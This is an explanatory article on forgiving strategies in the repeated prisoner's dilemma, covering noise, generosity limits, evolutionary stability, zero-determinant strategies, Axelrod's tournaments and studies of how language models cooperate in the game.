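# Forgiving Strategies in Learned Multi-Agent Systems

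## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how forgiveness is measured in it

In game theory, a forgiving strategy is a rule for dealing repeatedly with the same partner that leaves some defections unpunished or returns to cooperation after a period of punishment. A learned multi-agent system is a group of interacting programs whose behaviour comes from training or selection rather than explicit instructions. When such programs meet repeatedly, some pairs recover from a defection, while others keep retaliating indefinitely. Most research on this difference uses the prisoner's dilemma, played over many rounds.

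### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, defines the game by four payoffs: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the "sucker's payoff" S for cooperating against a defector. They must satisfy T > R > P > S. Theorists usually add R > (S + T)/2, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoff values from Axelrod's computer tournaments, which made the game famous, are still the usual ones. Each cell gives the player's points first and the partner's second.

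| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

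Repetition changes the calculation, because a defection now can cost the partner's cooperation later. Suppose that after every round the game goes on with probability w, and that the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 ever after. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0. According to a theorem that Axelrod cites, no way of playing beats steady cooperation against this partner as long as

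$$w \ge \max\left(\frac{T-R}{T-P},\ \frac{T-R}{R-S}\right).$$

With the tournament payoffs, the two fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3. At w = 2/3, a game lasts three rounds on average. The players must also not know which round is the last. If they do, neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

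Much of the theory uses a simpler version, the donation form, in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b, while a player who defects does nothing. Each player gets b − c if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets b and the cooperator loses c. This form is convenient because the ratio b/c alone determines how much cooperation is worth, and both fractions in the condition above become c/b. But it is a special case. Defecting always saves c in the donation form, whereas in the tournament table it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so a threshold worked out for one table does not carry over unchanged to the other.

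### Strategies that look back one round

A memory-one strategy sets the probability of cooperating based only on the outcome of the last round. It consists of four probabilities, one for each outcome, and an opening move. By convention the player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and was exploited by a partner who defected. The entries below follow the list in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026).

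| Strategy | Opening move | After CC | After CD (exploited) | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgiver | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Theorists like this family because it is tractable. When two memory-one players meet, the game is a Markov chain. The next outcome depends only on the present one, so theorists can compute exactly how often each outcome occurs in the long run. If every entry is 0 or 1, there are only sixteen such rules. With two rounds of memory there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* gives this increase as one reason longer-memory rules have had less attention.

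In generous tit-for-tat, q is the probability of cooperating after the other player defects. Pal and colleagues describe it as small, while *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) sets it at 1 − c/b, or 0.75 when the benefit b is four times the cost c. The theory of noisy games addresses which value is best and why.

The full grim trigger rule is to cooperate until the other player defects once, and then to defect forever. A memory-one player remembers only the last round, so the version in the table defects after anything except mutual cooperation. The two versions behave identically unless players make errors. The memory-one version can then return to cooperation if both players accidentally cooperate in the same round.

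Forgiver comes from *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), a study of a variant in which the players take turns. A player using it answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again, even if the partner has defected a second time in the meantime. The name is a little misleading, because Forgiver has a zero in the "exploited" column, the same as grim trigger.

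### What studies count as forgiveness

That zero matters because researchers use "forgiveness" for several different behaviours. One is cooperating in the round after being exploited. The forgiveness rate here is the probability of doing so, which is the entry in the CD column. Another is leniency, which means not retaliating for a first or isolated defection. A memory-one player can have a high forgiveness rate, but it cannot tell a first defection from a tenth. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, lets some defections pass at random, regardless of how many came before. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it needs two rounds of memory. A third behaviour is return to cooperation, which means cooperating again after a spell of punishment or mutual defection.

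Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, measured leniency and return to cooperation separately in 384 people who played for money in 2009 and 2010. In most treatments a computer reversed one intended move in eight. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, these players cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection. Once cooperation had broken down and they had begun to defect themselves, they went back to cooperating in only 18–33% of the rounds that followed. The same people in the same games look very forgiving on one count and not especially forgiving on the other. (In comparable games without errors the figures were 13–42% and 6–28%, so it was mainly leniency that rose with noise.)

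The measures can come apart completely within a few moves. Here is a player who follows Forgiver against a partner who defects four times:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player** | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| **Partner** | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | C |

The partner exploits the player in rounds 2 and 5, and the player defects in the next round both times. The forgiveness rate is therefore zero out of two, and there is no leniency either. Mutual defection occurs in rounds 3 and 6, and the player cooperates in the next round both times, so return to cooperation is two out of two. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, call players "more forgiving" partly because they return to cooperation more often after mutual defection. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models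 converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, instead uses the probability of cooperating after the partner's defection, whatever the player's own last move was, which gives two out of four. The same eight moves thus yield a forgiveness of 0, 1 or ½, depending on the definition.

A strategy can also be lenient but unforgiving. Fudenberg and colleagues include a version of grim trigger that ignores an isolated defection but defects forever after two consecutive rounds that each contain a defection.

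Another drawback of Affonso's pooled figure is that it depends on the player's partner. A Forgiver player facing always-defect is exploited in every other round and scores one half. The same player scores zero against a partner who defects only occasionally and never twice in a row.

Tit-for-tat is hard to classify. Axelrod calls it "completely forgiving after one punishment", yet it never cooperates immediately after being exploited or after mutual defection. Its forgiveness appears in the DC column. If the partner resumes cooperating while the tit-for-tat player is still punishing, the tit-for-tat player cooperates in the next round. Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift players cooperate after mutual defection without waiting for the partner to cooperate first, which makes a large difference when the original defection was accidental.

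These numbers mean little without a measure of reciprocity, which is the probability that a player cooperates after its partner cooperates minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner defects. Always-cooperate has the maximum leniency and a forgiveness rate of 1, but its reciprocity is 0 because it ignores the partner's moves. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1, and generous tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 − q.

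A few studies have a language model rate how forgiving the play is instead of calculating it from the moves. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal activity in a direction associated with forgiveness, and a second model rated how forgiving the result was. The ratings rose in every game, but in some prisoner's dilemma conditions they also rose when the researchers pushed the opposite way. Under strong pushes, the ratings matched the strategy's own forgiveness less closely, so such ratings are weak evidence about behaviour.

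From here on, "forgiving strategy" means any rule that shows leniency or returns to cooperation. The term describes only moves. Moral forgiveness means giving up resentment or a claim against a person while still judging that they did wrong, and counting moves cannot show whether that has happened.

### Two kinds of noise

Noise makes an intended cooperation turn into a defection or look like one, or the reverse. In an execution error, a player means to cooperate but defects instead. Fudenberg and colleagues used this kind of noise in their experiment and told players when their own move had flipped but not when their partner's had. Tirapongprasert and colleagues flip a tenth of their language models' moves in the same way. In an observation error, a player makes the intended move but the partner misreads it. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019)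 models this by giving each player only a good or bad signal of the other's move, with some probability that the signal misleads one player alone and some that it misleads both.

After an execution error, both players have the same record of moves, though only the player who made the error knows it was a slip. Their records differ after an observation error. If one player mistakes cooperation for defection, that player's record shows exploitation while the partner's shows mutual cooperation, so the retaliation that follows looks unprovoked to the partner. Either kind of error is enough to start two tit-for-tat players taking turns defecting until another error happens to stop them.

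Learning programs add another disturbance because they try random moves to find out which work best. Axelrod points out that an exploratory defection sets off grim trigger just as surely as a mistake does.

Noise also helps experimenters distinguish strategies. If two players cooperate in every round, nobody can tell from their moves whether they are using always-cooperate or grim trigger, because those rules differ only after a defection, which an error can cause. Pal and colleagues instead describe each possible last round to a language model and ask for its next move, fifty times per case. This fills in every column of the table, including for situations the model would seldom meet, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when given a long shared history.

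### What it means for a strategy to be learned

In evolutionary simulations no individual player learns anything. Zagorsky and colleagues wrote down 26 simple rules, computed what each earns against each of the others, and let the make-up of a population change according to

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - x^\top A x\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the share of players using rule $i$ and $A$ is the table of payoffs. A rule that earns more than the population average spreads and a rule that earns less dwindles. Theorists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. To report that a forgiving strategy "emerged" from such a process is to report that it won out over a particular set of rivals. The researchers had already put it on the list. Some simulations add mutation, which can bring in rules that were absent at the start, though still only from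 the space that the researchers allow.

Reinforcement learning works inside a single player. In its simplest form, Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future payoff from making move $a$ in situation $s$. After each round it shifts the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it has just found:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

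Here $r$ is the payoff of the round, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future. The program mostly picks the move with the higher estimate. If a forgiving strategy emerges, the claim is stronger than the evolutionary one because nobody wrote the strategy in. The designer still chose how much the program can remember, how far ahead it looks, and which opponent it trains against, often a copy of itself (self-play).

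The learned strategy can also result from too little experience. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), a Q-learner played against a grim-trigger partner that made a mistake on one move in a hundred. It learned grim trigger when it weighted future rewards heavily ($\gamma$ = 0.9) and always-defect when it weighted them lightly ($\gamma$ = 0.2). With an error-free partner, it learned grim trigger in both cases. An error-free partner never cooperates again after the first defection, so the learner gets few chances to return to mutual cooperation and correct its estimates there.

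Language models learn to play more indirectly. They first learn to predict human-written text, and developers then fine-tune them on examples and on ratings of their answers. In a typical experiment, the model's parameters stay fixed during the game, so it can adjust to its partner only through the record of past rounds in the prompt. Pal and colleagues note that these models train on the published literature, which includes forty years of papers on this game. A model that plays generous tit-for-tat may be working out which strategy scores well, but it may equally be repeating a well-known strategy or carrying over a conciliatory manner from its fine-tuning. The moves look the same in each case. Saying that forgiveness "emerged" therefore means little more than that the prompt didn't ask for it. Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers and found that the developer predicted cooperation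 better than a model's size or reasoning ability did. Affonso concludes that training shapes these dispositions, which is plausible, but a comparison of finished models cannot show which stage of training was responsible.

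## Theory: how much forgiveness pays when moves go wrong

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, in which every move was carried out as programmed. It does much worse when moves can go wrong, because a single slip makes two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. With the tournament payoffs, each player then alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 it got before the slip.

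A further mistake may or may not help. At any point in the feud one player is about to defect and the other to cooperate. If the mistake turns that defection into cooperation, the feud ends. If it turns the cooperation into a defection, both players have now defected, and they go on copying each other's defections until yet another mistake. Over a long game the pair wanders through all four outcomes and spends a quarter of its time in each, so each player cooperates half the time. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the resulting average per round:

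$$\frac{R+S+T+P}{4} = \frac{3+0+5+1}{4} = 2.25.$$

Two players who toss coins get exactly the same.

The error rate doesn't appear in this formula. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) found that tit-for-tat's performance collapses even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Rarer errors only delay the decline. If 1% of moves flip, a tit-for-tat player facing another cooperates in round t with probability ½(1 + 0.98<sup>t</sup>), or 91% in round 10, 68% in round 50 and 51% in round 200. A short experiment can therefore overstate how well tit-for-tat handles errors.

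The even split depends on errors being equally common in both directions. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that the split is determined by the ratio between the two kinds of error. If cooperation turns into defection three times as often as the reverse, their formula gives cooperation in a quarter of rounds and an average payoff of 1.69. If errors only turn cooperation into defection, both players end up defecting permanently.

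### The limit on generosity

Generous tit-for-tat shortens these feuds by forgiving each defection with probability q, so any retaliation may be the last. At q = 1/3, one accidental defection sets off two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes, and a higher q ends the feud sooner. However, a partner who notices the generosity can defect on purpose.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, have a short derivation of where the danger begins. Take the donation form, with its cost c and benefit b. Let x be how often a player cooperates in the long run, and y how often the partner does. The partner cooperates with probability q after a defection, and with a probability higher by r after cooperation, where r is the partner's reciprocity. Then y = q + rx, and the player's payoff per round is

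$$by - cx = bq + (br - c)\,x.$$

Each unit of cooperation costs the player c and brings back br. So cooperating pays only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b. Below that threshold the player does best to defect all the time, however pleasant the partner. A partner who always rewards cooperation has reciprocity 1 − q, which gives the limit:

$$q \le 1 - \frac{c}{b}.$$

With b = 4 and c = 1, the limit is 0.75. Against a partner who forgives at a rate of 0.9, steady cooperation earns 3 a round, while constant defection earns 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 because punishment is rare and brief.

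Something odd happens exactly at the limit. The term br − c is zero, so the player earns bq = b − c whatever it does. Exploiting the partner gains nothing, but neither does cooperating with it. A constant defector still gets 3 a round, while the generous partner loses 0.75. The limit thus marks the point at which exploitation stops being profitable for the exploiter, and it offers the generous player no protection against a partner who defects anyway. (Wolfe and Plotkin show that some populations of simple learners end up at this limit, and that a small push can dislodge them.)

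Noise lowers the limit, even though noise is what makes forgiveness useful. If a fraction ε of moves flip, the partner's reciprocity is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so the limit becomes 1 − c/[b(1 − 2ε)]. With b/c = 4 and one move in eight flipping, the error rate in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, the limit falls from 0.75 to 0.67. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that as the error rate approaches one half, tit-for-tat turns into random play, and the best reply to random play is always to defect.

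Molander's formula covers payoffs that don't fit the donation form:

$$q = \min\left(1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right).$$

Each term rules out one way of exploiting the generous player. Someone who defects once and then cooperates gets T, and in the next round gets R if the partner forgives and S if it doesn't. This does no better than two rounds of mutual cooperation if T + qR + (1 − q)S is at most 2R, which gives the left-hand term as the upper limit on q. Someone who defects in every round gets T with probability q and P otherwise, and keeping the average at or below R gives the right-hand term. For Axelrod's payoffs the terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 25%, which does not match the formula it prints. In the donation form both terms reduce to 1 − c/b.

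With Axelrod's payoffs, then, occasional defection is the main concern. Forgiveness of 0.4 is low enough that constant defection doesn't pay, but a partner can still profit by defecting now and then.

According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, a strategy of this type cooperates with a copy of itself at a long-run rate of q/(1 − p + q), where p is its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and q is its probability of cooperating after the other defects. With 1% errors, tit-for-tat has a p of 0.99 and a q of 0.01, so the rate is 0.01/0.02, or 50%. For generous tit-for-tat that forgives a defection with probability 1/3, the same errors make q about 0.337, and the rate is 0.337/0.347, or 97%. The table below gives the rate for several levels of forgiveness. The last two columns assume no errors, so exploitation is worthwhile there only if it yields more than 3, the payoff from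 steady cooperation.

| Forgiveness q | Cooperation with a copy, 1% errors | Payoff with a copy, 1% errors | Partner's payoff from defecting every other round | Partner's payoff from defecting always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 98% | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 1 (always-cooperate) | 99% | 2.99 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

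Most of the benefit comes from the first bit of forgiveness. Raising forgiveness from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.66 points a round, and raising it from there to the limit of 1/3 adds only 0.06, while losses to a defector keep growing. A cautious player therefore has little reason to forgive that much when errors are rare. Higher forgiveness is more useful when errors are frequent. If one move in eight flips, forgiveness of 0.1 yields 62% cooperation with a copy, and forgiveness of 1/3 yields 75%.

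Slightly exceeding the limit need not let defectors take over a whole population either. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove this for a mixture of always-defect, near-tit-for-tat, and generous players, in which better-scoring strategies grow at the expense of the rest. When the generous players stay below the limit, they can drive out everyone else from some starting mixtures. When they go somewhat above it and the payoffs are like Axelrod's, the near-tit-for-tat players survive alongside them, but the defectors can still die out.

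### Repairs that don't depend on luck

Generous tit-for-tat ends a cycle of retaliation by chance, while other strategies end it on a fixed schedule. The table below shows the moves when two copies of each strategy play each other and player A defects by mistake in round 2. Each cell lists A's move first.

| Round | 1 | 2 (A slips) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
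| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned R or T, and changes it if it earned P or S. After the slip, A has earned 5 and keeps defecting, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The repair takes one round of mutual defection, and neither player has to know who made the mistake.

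Because cooperation always returns so quickly, a player might be tempted to "slip" on purpose. A deliberate defection earns T and then P before cooperation resumes, where patience would have earned R twice. If the player discounts the next round by a factor γ, defecting does not pay as long as

$$T - R < \gamma\,(R - P).$$

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* derives this condition for a Q-learner that plays against its own strategy. Since γ is below 1, the condition can only hold if T + P < 2R. Axelrod's payoffs, the most famous version of the game, narrowly fail because T − R and R − P are both 2, so γ would have to be greater than 1. With these payoffs, the single round of punishment exactly cancels the gain from defection for a perfectly patient player and falls short for any less patient player. If the temptation is 4 instead of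 5, any γ above one half is enough. In the donation form, the condition is γ > c/(b − c), which requires the benefit to be more than twice the cost.

Win-stay, lose-shift also does poorly against constant defectors. It keeps trying to restart cooperation, so it cooperates in every second round. With Axelrod's payoffs, it averages 0.5 per round and the defector averages 3. If it played tit-for-tat instead, both would average about 1.

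The stability of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on players moving simultaneously. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares this game with one in which players take turns. With simultaneous moves, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if benefits are high enough and errors are rare enough. With alternating moves and errors, every memory-one strategy that can sustain full cooperation has to randomise between cooperating and defecting after mutual defection, and none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable.

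Contrite tit-for-tat repairs the damage by having the player who slipped accept the punishment. It tracks each player's "standing", which a player loses by defecting without provocation and regains by cooperating. A player using the strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. In the table, A's slip puts A in bad standing. B defects in round 3 and keeps its good standing because the defection was justified. A cooperates in that round, which restores its standing, and both cooperate in round 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the idea of atoning for one's own mistakes to Robert Sugden.

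A victim who plays contrite tit-for-tat always retaliates after an unprovoked defection, so the victim's forgiveness rate is zero. Because only the offender makes concessions, the strategy retaliates against a constant defector as reliably as tit-for-tat does, and the limit on generosity does not apply to it.

Contrition works only when both players agree on who defected first. After an observation error, the player who misread the move punishes a partner who is still in good standing, the partner punishes in turn, and the two return to alternating retaliation. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover from the same misreading within three rounds because they consider only whether the last round went well. Each strategy is therefore better suited to one kind of noise, and a study that uses only execution errors will overstate how well contrition handles noise in general.

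### Which strategies can last in a population

A strategy that does well with its own copies may still lose out when newcomers appear. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proves the claim in its title for games without errors, where a pure strategy is one that never randomises. Tit-for-tat and the more lenient tit-for-two-tats cooperate in every round when they meet, so neither outscores the other and the lenient players can multiply by chance. Suppose a few "suspicious" players then enter, who open with a defection and play tit-for-tat thereafter. A tit-for-tat player ends up alternating defections with them and averages 2.5 points a round. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the opening defection and gets 3 a round from then on, so leniency gains an advantage even though nobody has made a mistake.

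Axelrod had earlier claimed that tit-for-tat was stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that the theorems seem to conflict because they use different definitions of stability. Axelrod called a strategy stable if no newcomer could do strictly better against the residents than the residents did against one another, so his definition ignores newcomers that do equally well.

Errors break the ties, and a lemma in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) shows why. In the lemma, the difference between a resident's payoff and a newcomer's is a sum over all the histories at which the two would first move differently, weighted by how likely each history is to occur. Errors make every history occur now and then, so all of a strategy's responses affect its score, including its responses to the majority of histories that would otherwise never occur.

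Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that if there is always some chance of a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided that it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit-for-tat fails this test because the best reply to a tit-for-tat partner who has just defected by mistake is to forgive. The partner will cooperate next, so a player who forgives gets 3 a round from then on, while one who retaliates alternates between 5 and 0. Contrite tit-for-tat passes the test in long enough games, and win-stay, lose-shift passes if it meets the payoff condition above. But always-defect and the memory-one version of grim trigger also pass, so stability in this sense does not favour forgiving strategies over unforgiving ones.

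According to Imhof and colleagues, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1990 that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable among strategies of finite complexity and tit-for-tat is not, under Fudenberg and Maskin's definition of stability for games with errors.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) gives a stronger negative result for games without errors. Even a strategy that no single newcomer can beat is open to indirect invasion, in which a harmless newcomer that ties with the residents spreads by chance and makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. Every Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by switching strategy alone) can be undone this way, so populations should cycle between cooperation and defection, however sophisticated their members are.

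Their example begins with a population of tit-for-tat players. Always-cooperate players do just as well in this population and can become common by chance. A defector then does badly against the tit-for-tat players but very well against the always-cooperate players. In a long donation game, if always-cooperate makes up a share z of the population, the defector earns about bz and the residents earn b − c, so defection spreads once z exceeds 1 − c/b. This threshold is the same as the limit on generosity because a defector earns about the same whether three quarters of the players forgive everything and the rest forgive nothing, or everyone forgives three quarters of the time. With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is one half for a constant defector and one third for a player who defects every other round. These are the two terms of Molander's formula.

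Errors speed up the spread of unconditional cooperators among tit-for-tat players. In the payoffs Imhof and colleagues calculate, with 1% errors, a lone always-cooperate player in a tit-for-tat population averages about 2.96 because it never retaliates, while the tit-for-tat players average 2.25 with one another. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread without relying on chance. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) still finds in simulations that cooperation usually collapses because reciprocators drift into being too lenient, although large and varied populations slow the process.

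Win-stay, lose-shift blocks this route by exploiting unconditional cooperators, which keeps them rare. Tit-for-tat cannot distinguish an unconditional cooperator from another tit-for-tat player, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out, but win-stay, lose-shift can. If it defects by accident and goes unpunished, it earns T and keeps defecting until the next error. Its ability to keep defectors out over the long run depends on this exploitation.

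Imhof and colleagues modelled a large population with rare mutations and small errors. When the available strategies are always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, the population spends almost all its time playing always-defect. When win-stay, lose-shift is available instead of tit-for-tat, it prevails if b/c is above 3, at least when payoff differences have only a weak effect on reproduction. With all four strategies available, the threshold drops to 2. Tit-for-tat never prevails, but it can break up a population of defectors, which win-stay, lose-shift has trouble doing alone.

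There is also a case for prompt retaliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work by Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak on how large a group of invaders a population can withstand. No population can resist every group as large as itself, but in long games without errors, populations whose strategies never defect first and always retaliate at once can resist groups almost that large. The result does not extend to noisy games, where even a small group of tit-for-tat players who err less often than the residents can displace them.

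### Generous and extortionate strategies

All of this still leaves open how a player should divide the gains from cooperation with its partner. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that some memory-one strategies let one player fix a straight-line relationship between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Such strategies go by the name zero-determinant, after a step in the proof. If X uses one of them against Y, the payoffs satisfy

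$$\pi_X - \kappa = \chi\,(\pi_Y - \kappa),$$

where X chooses the baseline κ and the factor χ, within certain bounds.

An extortionate strategy sets κ to P, the payoff for mutual defection, and χ above 1. With χ = 2, X's gain over mutual defection is always twice Y's. With Axelrod's payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with probability 7/9 after mutual cooperation and 2/3 after exploiting the partner, and defects otherwise. If Y always cooperates, X averages 3.5 and Y 2.25. Y can do no better, because the two payoffs rise and fall together and any defection by Y lowers both.

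A generous strategy sets κ to R instead. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) defines it as a strategy whose user falls further short of the mutual-cooperation payoff than the partner does, and proves that such a strategy never defects first. With χ = 2 and Axelrod's payoffs, one example always cooperates after mutual cooperation or after exploiting the partner. It cooperates with probability 1/8 after being exploited and 1/4 after mutual defection. Against a constant defector it averages 0.78 and the defector 1.89, shortfalls of 2.22 and 1.11. The defector earns more than the generous player but would have earned 3 by cooperating. In the donation form, generous tit-for-tat at its limit is the extreme member of this family, reached as χ grows without bound and Y's payoff becomes fixed at R whatever Y does.

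Extortion does not require a low forgiveness rate. Another strategy that enforces the same two-to-one split cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/3 after exploiting the partner and 1/2 after being exploited. Its forgiveness rate of 1/2 alone would make it look more forgiving than generous tit-for-tat, whose rate is 1/3. It can be recognized as extortionate because it never cooperates after mutual defection and repeatedly breaks mutual cooperation with unprovoked defections.

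Whether extortionate or generous strategies do better depends on how often a strategy meets its own copies. An extortioner never scores less than its partner. But when two extortioners meet, each would have to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so they get 1 point a round. For two generous players, the same calculation applies with R as the baseline, so neither falls short of it and both get 3. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed in 2013 that selection favours generous strategies in all but very small populations. In a population of two, a player never meets a copy, so only outscoring the other player matters.

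*The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) examined how extortioners fare against standard memory-one strategies in the donation game. García and van Veelen summarize this line of research as showing that extortion can help cooperation get started but is never a stable outcome of evolution. This fits the payoffs, since an extortioner can compete with defectors and rewards its partner for cooperating, but then loses out to players who cooperate with their own kind.

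How players change their strategies also affects which strategies survive. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) placed five strategies on a network. When players copied more successful neighbours, extortion always died out. When they switched to whatever would pay better against their current neighbours, extortion and unconditional cooperation both survived, provided that the temptation to defect was large enough or some players had many more neighbours than others. A player who copies a successful extortioner ends up next to another extortioner, and both then earn very little. A player who looks for the best reply to an extortioner will cooperate with it, which allows extortion to survive.

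## Evolutionary simulations and computer tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran two tournaments in which every program played every other. The first had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both. Axelrod called it forgiving because it resumes cooperation as soon as its partner does, no matter how many times the partner has defected.

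Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran programs running again and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came third in the original, won 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Such routines were of little use in a tournament without errors. When Knight and colleagues made 1% of moves flip, Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. (They add that this is a slightly unfair test, since many entrants would have built in some error correction if the rules had included noise.)

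Tit-for-tat also benefited from the programs it faced. Many entrants knew the results of the first tournament and designed their programs to get along with tit-for-tat, and on average the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds. Adding the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament was enough to push tit-for-tat down to fourth. A generous zero-determinant strategy won, and generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of one third came third. Among 272 strategies, tit-for-tat was not in the top 16. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament and likewise found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the design, the payoffs and the criterion for winning.

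### Why harsh strategies have to come first

In an evolutionary simulation, unlike a tournament, the mix of opponents changes as successful strategies spread. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund started with about a hundred randomly chosen strategies. Each consisted of two probabilities, one of cooperating after the partner cooperated and one of cooperating after the partner defected.

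At first, strategies close to always-defect spread by exploiting the many players who cooperated indiscriminately. In most runs they stayed dominant. But when the starting mix included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, that strategy survived in small numbers until the defectors had run out of players to exploit. It then displaced the defectors. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgave about a third of defections, later replaced it.

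A calculation for pairs of strategies shows why generous players could not overtake defectors on their own. With Axelrod's payoffs, long games and 1% errors, tit-for-tat players outscore defectors once they make up about 1% of the population. Generous players need about 35%, because they lose a third of a point per round against defectors. Once tit-for-tat is common, however, a single generous player averages 2.92 points per round, while tit-for-tat players average 2.25 against one another.

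Sigmund told Discover magazine that he did not want to give the impression that such generosity was "the usual thing". The outcome depended on including a near-copy of tit-for-tat at the start, stopping new strategies from entering later, and letting players respond only to their partner's last move.

Nowak and Sigmund relaxed the last two restrictions in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993). Players could also respond to their own last move, and random new strategies appeared from time to time over millions of generations. Populations switched abruptly between long periods of defection and of cooperation. Most runs ended in cooperation, usually among players close to win-stay, lose-shift rather than generous tit-for-tat. Unlike generous players, win-stay, lose-shift players keep unconditional cooperators rare, which leaves defectors less to exploit.

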